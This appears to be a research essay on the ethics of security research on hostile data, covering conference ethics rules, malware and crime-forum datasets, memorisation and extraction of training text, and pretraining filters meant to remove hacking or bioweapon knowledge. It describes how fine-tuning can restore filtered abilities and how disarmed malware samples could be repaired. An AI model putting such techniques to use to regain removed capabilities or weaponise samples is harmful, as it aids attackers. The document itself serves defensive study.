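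The chairs can also publish a paper with a statement about its ethics. USENIX did this with a paper submitted for 2023 because some of its experiments had raised significant ethical concerns. The organisers first consulted every ethics committee member without a conflict of interest. Supporters say such statements make the decision transparent and warn others not to copy the methods. Critics reply that the authors still get a publication, and that preprints often circulate without the statement.

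The ethics committee normally sees only papers that a reviewer has flagged. This is a serious weakness in reviewing work on models trained on hostile data, because a paper about a more accurate malware model can look like routine engineering. A reviewer who checks the error rates carefully may never ask what else the model could do. One interviewee suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers, which would at least show how much reviewers miss.

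Many researchers complain that conference review comes too late to prevent harm from the experiment. This is a fair objection when the harm comes from collecting data, but it applies less to releasing the model, which the lab may not have done yet. The researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether conferences should publish unethical work that is already finished, but they agreed that a paper should not appear if publishing it would cause harm. Reviewers can act on this only if the lab has kept the model offline, and USENIX Security allows authors to post preprints during review.

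Decisions also vary between conferences and reviewers. One of Hantke's interviewees had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that some reviewers insist ethics is clear-cut, yet would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall and approve of breaching China's Great Firewall.

As of early 2026, IEEE S&P and NDSS had research ethics committees, while CCS left ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks. None of the three required every paper to have an ethics section. In its 2026 call, CCS did not strictly require board approval but asked authors to reason about ethics beyond what a board would demand. The forum lab could therefore face quite different expectations for the same paper depending on where it submitted.

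### Counting ethics discussions in papers

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read 1,154 papers from 2024 and found that 315, or 27%, discussed ethics in some form. The human-subjects test seems to influence whether authors discuss ethics, as well as what boards review. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest.

Hantke and colleagues got a lower figure for the same year, 22.3%, because they counted differently. They collected text from sections with "ethic" in the heading, used software to pick out its most characteristic terms, and edited the list by hand. A program then counted every paper that contained at least one of the terms. This method let them cover papers back to 2000, and they found almost no such vocabulary until the late 2000s. But the method can miss authors who discuss ethics in other words, for instance by explaining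 that their dataset is public and contains nothing harmful.

The two results differ less than they appear to. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a dedicated ethics section in 270 papers (23% of the total), which nearly matches the keyword count. Much of the gap may therefore come from the 45 papers that discussed ethics, in a few cases at length, without a dedicated section. The two teams also compiled slightly different sets of papers.

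Both counts measure what authors wrote, which is a poor guide to what they did. Sri Ramulu's team also interviewed 24 researchers. Several had dropped projects because they could find no ethical way to do them, so those projects produced no papers to count. Most of the 24 had no formal training in ethics and had learned from advisers, colleagues and experience. They had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues.

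### Three years of rules at USENIX Security

USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, has changed the conference's ethics rules in each of its last three editions. For 2025 it required a section on ethics and another on sharing data and code, and gave authors an extra page for them. That year's guidelines were advisory. Authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but could choose their own method.

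Many authors were unprepared for the new requirement. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. The figure therefore mostly reflects authors missing a new rule rather than doing unethical research. The chairs rejected 245 papers for breaking submission rules in that cycle and 105 in the next, so most authors seem to have learned the rules quickly.

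For 2026, USENIX required authors by default to provide a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the research or its publication might affect, including the research team, companies and society at large. For each group, authors had to describe possible harms, including violations of rights that cause no tangible damage, and explain which harms they had reduced and which remained. They then had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the analysis was missing, was inadequate or had the wrong heading.

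Under the 2026 rules, neither a board's approval nor an earlier paper's use of the same procedure could replace the analysis, though earlier studies had relied on one or the other. A team citing Karami's booter study would have had to make its own case.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered help with the new requirement. It lists stakeholders including the people whose details appear in a dataset, adversaries who might misuse the results, and other researchers who might reuse the work and inherit its harms. The last group is easy to forget, but if the forum lab publishes a model that has memorised card numbers, every team that builds on it inherits the problem. The guide deals mainly with identifying stakeholders, so the lab would still have to decide how much criminal misuse it could accept in exchange for better fraud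 detection.

USENIX made the ethics appendix optional for 2027 but strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, can ask for more information, and can recommend rejection. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if authors and reviewers can recognise those risks, but the Minnesota study gives reason to doubt that they can. Its authors believed that they were not studying people, and its reviewers dropped the one recorded concern.

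### Whether mandatory statements help

The best argument for a mandatory ethics statement is that researchers who most need to think about ethics often do not realise that it applies to them, and an optional appendix is unlikely to reach them. More than half of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and now uses that work as a starting point for new papers. Published statements also give newcomers examples to learn from, which matters because few people in the field have had formal training in ethics.

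The main objection is that compulsory statements encourage box-ticking. Two junior interviewees described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Some researchers with mathematical papers did not know what to write. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues feared that routine statements would make the serious ones less valuable.

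The evidence does not settle whether the rule changed researchers' plans. Both teams relied on interviews, and nobody appears to have compared projects before and after the rule. The copied statements show that a conference can make authors include a section much more easily than it can make them think about the contents. But an author who pastes in a paragraph would probably have written nothing under an optional rule, so the copying mostly wastes reviewers' time.

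Hantke and colleagues recommend that every author answer four short questions, about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. Authors whose work raises no real concerns could then certify that a longer discussion is unnecessary. This would suit research on hostile data fairly well. Someone submitting a proof could finish in a minute, while a team that trained a model on malware would at least have to consider who might use the model. The certificate would still depend on the author's honesty and imagination, so reviewers should be able to challenge it.

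### The duty to share and the exemption for risk

USENIX Security's rules on openness have become stricter while its ethics rules have loosened. The conference introduced its open-science policy in the 2025 call for papers, which told authors to make their results public or explain why they could not (USENIX, 2024). For 2026 it also expected them to make their artifacts, including datasets, code and trained models, available when they submitted the paper. Reviewers need artifacts to check results, such as a claim that a malware detector catches 99% of samples, and other researchers need them to build on the work.

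The same policy lets authors withhold dangerous artifacts. In the 2026 call, USENIX gave the example of preventing attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". That wording suits an exploit for a single flaw, because most of the danger passes once people have installed a patch. It is less suited to a model that writes phishing emails, since no patch will make people immune to them. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as a possible reason for withholding an artifact, which covers the phishing model better, but it does not specify how large the risk must be.

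In its 2026 artifact instructions, USENIX let authors withhold an artifact as too dangerous only if reviewers approved the reason. If reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the artifact or their paper would not be published. Without such checks, a team could cite security to hide a model that does not work. Authors also had to publish everything not sensitive, and the organisers suggested depositing the rest in an archive that lets the owner approve each request for access.

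These rules have different consequences for different models trained on malware. A lab would usually struggle to justify withholding a malware classifier. Attackers could use the classifier to test their programs, but they can already test them against commercial antivirus products, so publishing it often adds little risk. The lab might have a good reason to restrict the malware samples while publishing the classifier and its code.

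A lab whose model writes working malware has a much stronger claim to the exemption, but a capable attacker may be able to rebuild the model if the lab releases its training code, settings and a list of publicly available samples. Reviewers should therefore consider what someone could do with all the released artifacts together. The lab could still release its test results and the code that calculates them, which would let others check part of the work.

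For 2026, the conference required authors to put public artifacts in a permanent archive rather than on GitHub or personal websites, where files can disappear. This preserves research data but makes it hard to undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. The general call also required anything authors supplied at submission to stay public as a condition of acceptance, although the artifact instructions allowed restricted access for sensitive material. A cautious lab might therefore have decided it was safer not to show reviewers its model at all.

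The 2027 rules deal with this better by letting authors give reviewers an artifact in confidence and state that they will not publish it, so reviewers can test a dangerous model without its release. But the open-science appendix is still compulsory, while the ethics appendix is not. A lab that withholds a model trained on hostile data must therefore explain its decision in writing, whereas a lab that releases one must explain why this is safe only if a reviewer asks.

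### Researchers' wellbeing and earlier review

Some harms occur long before anyone submits a paper, and researchers may be the first people at risk. Students often have to read the forum posts or extremist messages that a lab uses to train a classifier. Researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about psychological harm from work on child sexual exploitation, as well as legal trouble and harassment after publication. USENIX also notes in its 2025 guidelines that an internet provider might draw false conclusions about a researcher who collects data from disreputable websites on a home connection.

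In 2025 USENIX told teams to consider their members' wellbeing. For 2026 it expected them to describe the steps they had taken and the risks that remained, and to show that the most junior members had been free to make decisions that were right for them. This last condition matters because a doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor's request to label thousands of violent posts. A conference can only read the team's account after the student has done the labelling. An ethics board could ask about it beforehand, unless it has ruled that the project is outside its authority.

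Several researchers have therefore proposed reviewing security projects before they start. Hantke and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers register their plans in advance, as medical researchers do. In the same year, Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues proposed federated review boards as a practical way to provide early review. Many of the researchers Sri Ramulu's team interviewed wanted a field-wide body that could advise authors throughout a project. Such a body could help researchers who have no board of their own and bring together expertise that few universities have.

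Nobody has worked out who would staff or pay for a service that gives researchers early ethics advice. Three junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult ethics committees early, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that had answered authors' ethical questions but closed because few people used it. Authors who do not see an ethical problem in their work are unlikely to ask for advice, so a voluntary service may miss the projects that most need it.

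Smaller changes to ethics review may be easier to make. Hantke's interviewees strongly supported adding outside ethics experts to conference committees, which USENIX Security did in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical members. They also liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences but doubted it was practical, since different organisations run them. Hantke and colleagues instead propose a shared steering body that would set common policies and advise on difficult projects at the design stage. Each conference would keep its own committee for individual papers. They have started a public wiki of existing policies as a first step.

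The forum lab would benefit most from advice before it copies any posts, when it can still keep victims' details out of the training data or decide not to collect private messages. The lab would need a second review before releasing the model, because only then could it show reviewers what the model had memorised and what it could do.

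## How malware and cybercrime datasets are shared

A lab that studies crime forums may not need to copy any posts itself. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, collects posts from dozens of these forums and supplies them to academics whose universities sign an agreement. A lab that studies malware can download working programs, disabled programs, numerical descriptions of programs, or just statistics about their code.

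### Live and disarmed malware

VirusShare is probably the largest public source of live malware. It offered 41,680,896 files for download when *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) described it. Someone who has a live sample can take its code apart, run it on an isolated machine to record which servers it contacts, or measure any property that a new detector might need. They can also infect other people's computers with it, by accident or on purpose.

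A lab that wants to train a malware detector also needs harmless programs, which VirusShare does not contain. These are hard to share because ordinary software has owners who may object to copying. Joyce and colleagues still tell teachers who ask that they cannot legally supply harmless files. Malware authors are unlikely to sue over copying, so a lab can obtain ten million malicious programs more easily than ten million harmless ones. Researchers often improvise when they need harmless programs. For example, *RS-Del* (2023), which presents a method for making malware detectors harder to fool, used the Windows programs from a virtual machine and assumed that they were harmless.

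Disarmed samples are a compromise. In 2020 the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a dataset covering nearly 20 million Windows programs that they had collected between January 2017 and April 2019. It includes 9,919,251 malicious files in disarmed form. A Windows program begins with headers, which tell the operating system how to load it. Harang and Rudd (2020) set two header fields to zero, the one that gives the type of processor the program was built for and the one that gives the part of Windows it runs under. This stops Windows from running the file but leaves the rest of the program intact.

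A researcher can therefore examine the code of a disarmed sample and measure it in new ways, but must repair it before watching it run. Harang and Rudd left out the harmless programs because of possible intellectual property claims, and supplied only measurements of them. A researcher can test how much of the malware a new measurement helps to catch, but needs other harmless files to find out how often it causes false alarms.

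SOREL-20M is valuable mainly for its size. Antivirus companies need detectors that wrongly flag fewer than one harmless file in a thousand, and a small test set gives unreliable estimates of such rare mistakes. Harang and Rudd found that they needed three to four million test files to rank detectors consistently, while EMBER, the earlier standard dataset, had 200,000 test files.

### The case for releasing SOREL-20M

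The main objection to the release is that attackers could use the files. In its announcement of the dataset, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), Sophos AI replied that making the samples run again would take knowledge, skill and time. It accepted that a skilled attacker might still learn techniques from them or reuse parts, but argued that attackers had easier and cheaper sources. Because the malware had been circulating for a while, the team also expected that its control servers were gone and that antivirus products would recognise nearly all of it. They published each file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that identifies it, so that antivirus companies could add detection for any files they had missed.

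Sophos AI also pointed to public attack tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, which help defenders understand the attacks they face. Finally, it expected a shared dataset to speed up progress in malware detection, as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had done in image recognition.

The strongest of these arguments is that attackers have easier sources. An attacker who wants old malware can get working copies from VirusShare, so releasing ten million disabled ones adds little risk. The argument about skill is weaker, because Sophos AI changed two header fields to prevent accidents, and coding agents have since reduced the skill needed to reverse such changes. The claim about dead servers was a prediction, but anyone can check the claim about antivirus products because the dataset records how many scanners detected each file.

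Sophos AI's arguments for releasing malware samples would not justify releasing a model that writes new malware. Its samples were old and recognisable, whereas a generative model might produce programs that no antivirus company has seen. The argument that malware is already available elsewhere also depends on what others have released. It could not have justified the first large public archive of live malware, and it becomes easier to make each time somebody publishes something more harmful.

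### Features instead of files

In 2018, the security company Endgame released EMBER, a dataset of features (numbers computed from each file) for 1.1 million Windows programs, without the programs themselves. The current version of the format represents each program as 2,568 numbers, from which nobody could rebuild a working program. They record, for instance, how often each byte value occurs, how large the file is, whether its digital signature is self-signed, and how many times it contains certain telling pieces of text.

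With features alone, researchers can train a detector and compare it fairly with other people's, but they cannot investigate whether the standard measurements miss something important. Some research on evasion is also impossible, because a researcher who alters feature values to fool a detector cannot tell whether any working program would produce them.

EMBER2024, the latest version, covers 3,238,315 files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. Joyce and colleagues chose them from files that people submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, which scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware.

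Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. On a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms, where a perfect detector scores 1, their detector scored 0.997 on ordinary files and only 0.57 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop occurred because the second test had far fewer malicious files for each harmless one, which by itself lowers the score. But the detector scored 0.90 on malware families that were missing from its training data, in a test with an even smaller share of malicious files, so most of the drop probably comes from the challenge files being evasive. The dataset used for this research contains no malware. It does list files that once evaded every scanner, which could be risky to publish, but Joyce and colleagues included a file only after at least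 five antivirus products could detect it.

More than 600 publications from over 350 institutions have cited the original EMBER dataset, and some high schools teach with it. Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of these papers with help from GPT-4o and found that about 36% concerned defence and 18% concerned attacks, such as ways for malware to evade detectors. Feature datasets therefore also help people study attacks, although much of that work is meant to expose weaknesses that defenders can fix.

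Releasing features instead of malware files offers less protection than it seems to if the dataset also includes the files' hashes, as EMBER2024 does. The *RS-Del* team wanted to repeat earlier work that had published hashes but not the malware itself, so they looked up the hashes on VirusShare and downloaded the raw samples. Joyce and colleagues, who created EMBER2024, make this easier by supplying code that downloads the original files for anyone with a VirusTotal access key. This in effect leaves VirusTotal to decide who gets live malware, which seems reasonable because VirusTotal can withdraw a key, whereas a university lab cannot recall files it has posted online.

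### Metrics from malware source code

Compiled malware is laborious to modify, but anyone who can program can adapt malware source code. Researchers who study this source code have therefore had good reason to publish only metrics, such as the number of lines or the complexity of each function.

*Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) compared the leaked source code of 658 malicious programs from VX-Underground, an online malware archive, with 200 popular software packages and 49 open-source security tools. The researchers published the metrics for each project in a public repository. One measure was an estimate of the labour each program had required. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) studied complexity and code reuse in malware, following up the same researchers' earlier measurements of 151 samples.

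Someone who downloads such metrics can study whether malware has become more complex or whether its authors write tidier code than other programmers. They cannot train a useful detector on a few hundred rows of statistics, let alone a model that writes malware. They also cannot check that the researchers computed the metrics correctly without the source code. The researchers have avoided spreading that code further, but a determined reader can still get it from VX-Underground, which is public.

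### What happened after the Zeus and Mirai leaks

When the source code of working malware leaks, other programmers can build new malware from it. The source code of Zeus, a program that stole banking passwords, began to circulate publicly in 2011. Within about a year, criminals were selling Ice IX and Citadel, both built from the Zeus code. Microsoft estimated in 2013 that Citadel had caused more than $500 million in losses.

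The Mirai botnet flooded websites with traffic from hijacked cameras, routers and other devices. One of its creators posted the source code on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, in autumn 2016. That November, an attacker using a modified version disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers kept using Mirai and its variants after the leak.

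The leaks show that criminals will readily adopt good source code, but they are an imperfect guide to what a researcher's release would do. Both leaks contained complete toolkits that had already worked in real attacks, including the software for controlling infected machines. Researchers more often release old compiled samples whose control servers are probably offline. Nobody knows how much of the later crime would have happened anyway, because attackers could have bought or written something else. The leaks also let defenders read the code and improve their detection.

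The comparison is weak for SOREL-20M, whose files are disabled and hard to modify. It is more relevant to a model that writes malware, because the model outputs source code that users can adapt themselves or ask the model to adapt. Even then, the comparison holds only if that code works about as well as Zeus or Mirai.

### How the Cambridge agreement works

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre limits who receives its data, whereas disarming, features and metrics limit what a dataset contains. Its main dataset, CrimeBB, held 48 million posts from four forums in 2018. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that the dataset had grown to more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages by 2025. Academics who sign up get the full text of the posts. The Centre's software records where images appeared but does not download them.

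Access to the copy is restricted even though anyone can read many of these forums. Pastrana and colleagues were concerned that someone could use such a large collection to identify members, for example by comparing their posts. This would be much harder for someone reading one thread at a time.

A researcher who wants data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre first submits a formal application with a brief description of the project, which the Centre uses to judge whether the data is relevant (Pete and Chua, *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*). The University of Cambridge then signs a licence with the researcher's institution. The main condition is that the purpose must be to tackle cybercrime, according to Clayton, the Centre's founding director, in his 2020 talk *Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*. The Centre may relax this condition for data that is entirely its own, but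 Clayton described himself as "not very flexible" about the terms for recipients. The Centre shares data with academics and not for commercial purposes, so a university lab building a fraud detector should qualify, but a security company that wanted the same data for a product would not.

Once the institution has signed, the researcher gets access to a download site and instructions for setting up the database. New copies of the data become available automatically. In return, researchers must tell the Centre who is using the data and what they publish from it (Wilson, Vu and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism*). They must also acknowledge the Centre in their papers.

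Signing up institutions takes effort, and some users complain of administrative delays, but the data is still widely used. Pankow and colleagues counted agreements covering 473 researchers at 109 institutions in 31 countries. They found 131 publications that used the Centre's data, 51 of them by people with no current affiliation to it. Many users are criminologists and psychologists who could not have collected the posts themselves. Clayton originally complained that companies supplied data under secrecy agreements, so nobody could check anyone else's results. A common licence largely solves that problem without making the data public.

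The Centre supplies new data quickly because criminals' habits change and old posts lose their value. Its founding director told Pankow and colleagues that staff "haven't necessarily looked at it first", so researchers may be the first to discover stolen card numbers in the data they download. The forum lab would still have to remove victims' details before training, just as if it had copied the forum itself.

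The Centre also has trouble tracking what people do with its data. For the ten-year review, Pankow and colleagues had to search Google Scholar for papers that mentioned the Centre, and they expect to have missed some. When they emailed 452 people who had signed agreements, 74 messages bounced, and they note that junior researchers often change universities. None of this suggests misuse, but the Centre would probably have similar trouble finding every copy of a model trained on its data.

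### Who may share a model trained on the data

Clayton's outline of the Cambridge licence and the description by Wilson and colleagues cover purpose, access and publications, but not models trained on the posts. A lab that trains a scam classifier on CrimeBB therefore cannot tell from these descriptions whether it may publish the classifier. The lab might argue that a model's parameters are not the data, and Cambridge might respond that a model that can reproduce posts amounts to a copy of them.

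The gap matters because a model can give people who never signed the licence an ability it was meant to control. Researchers using the Centre's data have built tools that link accounts belonging to the same person, by matching email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, and that recognise programmers from short pieces of code. These are useful for studying how criminals work, but if a team trained a model to do the same and put it online, someone who had never signed an agreement could use it to identify forum members. Pastrana and colleagues gave this misuse as an example when they explained why they would not publish the posts.

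The Centre has one way of avoiding this difficulty with its own classifiers, which label each post by its type, the author's intent and the kind of crime. It puts the labels in PostCog, a search website for registered users, who can then find, for example, every post about stolen passwords without having a copy of the classifiers.

Malware researchers have shared trained models more freely than malware files. Joyce and colleagues released 14 classifiers with EMBER2024, although they could not release the programs used to train them. Harang and Rudd released ten with SOREL-20M. This practice suits small classifiers, but it does not establish how to handle a language model trained on the same malware. Harang and Rudd published their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows reuse for almost any purpose but was not written to address that question.

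Some data licences cover models. The 2021 permissive version of the Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement puts no restrictions on the results of analysing the data, and it expressly counts machine-learning models as results. That gives researchers certainty, but the licence would be a poor choice for data from a crime forum, because a lab would have to include the licence when redistributing the posts but could freely publish a model that had memorised them.

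The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) takes the opposite approach with human genetic data. It has long let anyone download some datasets while restricting others to approved researchers with approved projects. In 2025 it told those researchers not to give outsiders generative models trained on restricted data, and not to keep the models after the project ended, because a model might reveal records from its training data.

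The NIH approach would suit the victims' details in CrimeBB, where the danger also lies in what a model might reveal about people. It fits malware less well, because a model trained on malware may reveal nothing private and still be dangerous because of what it can write. A lab could also build an equally dangerous model from unrestricted samples, and a rule about the training data would not cover that model.

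Cambridge could deal with most cases by adding a short clause to its licence. The clause might let researchers publish a classifier after checking that it does not reveal posts or identify members, but allow them to share a generative model only with others who have signed the agreement. Until the terms are clear, the forum lab should ask for written permission before it trains any model. Otherwise it may finish its paper and find that a conference expects it to publish the model while Cambridge objects.

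## What a model retains from hostile training data

A model loses much of what makes its training data sensitive, but it can also gain abilities that nobody could get by reading the files. Cambridge could treat every model like its training data, much as the NIH does with generative models trained on its restricted genetic data. That rule would be easy to understand, but it fits badly because of these differences.

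A model trained on hostile data may memorise exact text, including personal details. It may learn to recognise hostile content, or to produce it. Its general disposition may also change, so that it behaves differently in conversations unrelated to the training data.

A classifier mainly retains the ability to recognise hostile content. It returns only labels, so it cannot reproduce a card number or write a scam or a threat. Someone who queries it may still be able to guess from an unusually confident answer that a particular post was in the training data. A generative model, including the language model inside a downloadable text classifier, can retain the ability to recognise hostile content, reproduce card numbers, and write scams and threats.

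### Memorised text and how researchers measure it

A model has memorised a passage if training on it has made the model unusually likely to output it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training text and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

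A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which means longer matches are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

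Their more sensitive test multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of the whole continuation. The researchers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and use the unseen passages to set a threshold. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, a training passage counts as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than the fifth most probable unseen passage. By this standard, OLMo had memorised about 2.6% of the 50-token continuations. Rates vary a lot between models and methods, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

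A model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. If a continuation has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of success. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no sign that the model had memorised *Killer Instinct*, another novel in its training data.

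Which figure to use depends on the purpose of the rule. Victims of card fraud need to know what a criminal could extract from the forum model with realistic effort. If Cambridge argued that the model contained a copy of its posts, the larger figure would be more relevant. The model may retain more than either figure shows, because a passage that fails the test may still be in the parameters, and a different prompt might extract it.

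The forum lab could run this test more cleanly than most developers because it controls the corpus. It could set aside a random sample of posts before training and use it as the unseen text. It should remove duplicates first, since sellers repost the same advertisements and a copy left in the training data would spoil the comparison. Removing duplicates also reduces memorisation. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), earlier studies consistently found more memorisation in larger models and for text that appeared more often. Card numbers are short, but most of their digits are close to random, so a model that completes one correctly has probably memorised it.

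### Masking personal details before training

The lab can avoid much of this risk by keeping personal details out of the training text. Masking replaces each detail with a marker for its type, such as "card number". A classifier can still learn that a post listing fifty card numbers is probably selling stolen ones. Masking reduced DarkBERT's accuracy only slightly.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, notes in passing that developers of large models routinely remove personal information from web text. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security model whose developers drew most of their pretraining text from FineWeb, a web corpus from which personal information had already been removed. They also collected about 459,000 documents from security sources, which FineWeb's cleaning could not have covered. The forum lab would be starting with data that no one had cleaned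 in this way.

Masking software finds email addresses and card numbers easily because they follow fixed patterns. It is more likely to miss a victim's name in a boast, a home address spread over three messages or a phone number with words between the digits. It also leaves each author's writing style intact, which could still link pseudonyms to people. Some projects cannot mask everything. For example, a team that links accounts by cryptocurrency wallet needs the wallet addresses, though it could replace each one with a consistent code.

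Masking protects the people in the data but does little to limit what a generative model can do, so a model trained on perfectly masked scam messages can still write scams.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer could stop a model from producing dangerous content by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this and covers biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, it measured proxy knowledge, meaning facts close to the dangerous ones but fairly harmless in themselves.

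The team started from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects and had a language model list their key terms. They then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. In a weaker version, a classifier checked flagged documents during the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

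The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the proxy questions, they scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could see all the options. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, but they still did worse than the unfiltered model. When developers had previously tried to suppress such knowledge after pretraining, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undid the suppression.

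O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could easily continue for longer. They think finding good training text would be harder, since the proxy documents and test questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also did not stop the models from answering questions well when the team put a relevant passage in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore not need the knowledge in its parameters.

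A later experiment is less reassuring about fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because predicting medical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a much broader subject. Still, a developer who says that filtering makes a model resistant to fine-tuning should specify which ability the model resists regaining.

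Glarou and Jaggi got better results by using the removed text in training: after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made medical text less probable. This did little damage to the largest model's general performance, and the model then needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up. The total, 2.09 million tokens, was still only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

Both methods need a hostile corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used one to build their list of terms, and Glarou and Jaggi trained against theirs. A norm that keeps dangerous text out of released models should therefore not stop researchers from collecting it. Filtering also produces a ready-made collection of the most dangerous documents, which O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish.

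*Position* raises a different objection, that the same tools could remove historical events or political views from a model. Someone who filtered a widely used public dataset could even affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Developers could partly address this by publishing their criteria and how much they removed, without having to publish the documents.

### Whether the biology results apply to hacking

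If filtering worked as well for hacking as for biology, a developer could release a capable open model that had learned little about writing exploits. Several 2026 experiments offer evidence on whether it does, but none is conclusive.

The most direct evidence comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They filtered out computer security research papers, material on virology and nuclear physics, and Lisp code. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they kept virology and excluded the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind on the excluded material and regained less of it after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar trend for medicine when they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents.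 Their largest filtered models did only as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

These trends are encouraging for developers of large models, but Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts security papers, not whether it can find a flaw or write an exploit. Their results across model sizes are also averages over security, nuclear physics and Lisp, so they do not show how much of the trend comes from security.

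Filtering will probably work less well for hacking, because writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which no developer of a coding model would remove. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it can already do much of an attacker's work. Roland and colleagues themselves warn that separating overlapping abilities may be impossible by any method. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks dangerous sentences in training text instead of deleting them. When the researchers moved from biology to security, harmless knowledge was so close to the dangerous kind that they had to add extra examples of harmless security knowledge to stop their model refusing too much.

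Text for retraining is also much easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues counted on attackers struggling to assemble good biology data, but anyone can read public reports of software flaws, often with working demonstrations. *CyberFactory* (2026) presents an automated way to turn these reports into exercises with checkable answers. OpenAegis, a model trained on the exercises, solved 58.1% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test built on real software flaws, when given an hour per task. Its developers built it for defence and plan to release both the method and the model, but an attacker could use the same reports to restore what a filter had removed.

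Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered model learned the excluded subjects about as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training. This is a serious problem for hacking, since instructions turn up in bug reports, forum answers and code comments that nobody has labelled. The researchers' own method directs what a model learns from labelled text into separate modules that a developer can later remove. It lowered the figure to 60%, because much of what the model learned from unlabelled text ended up in the same modules.

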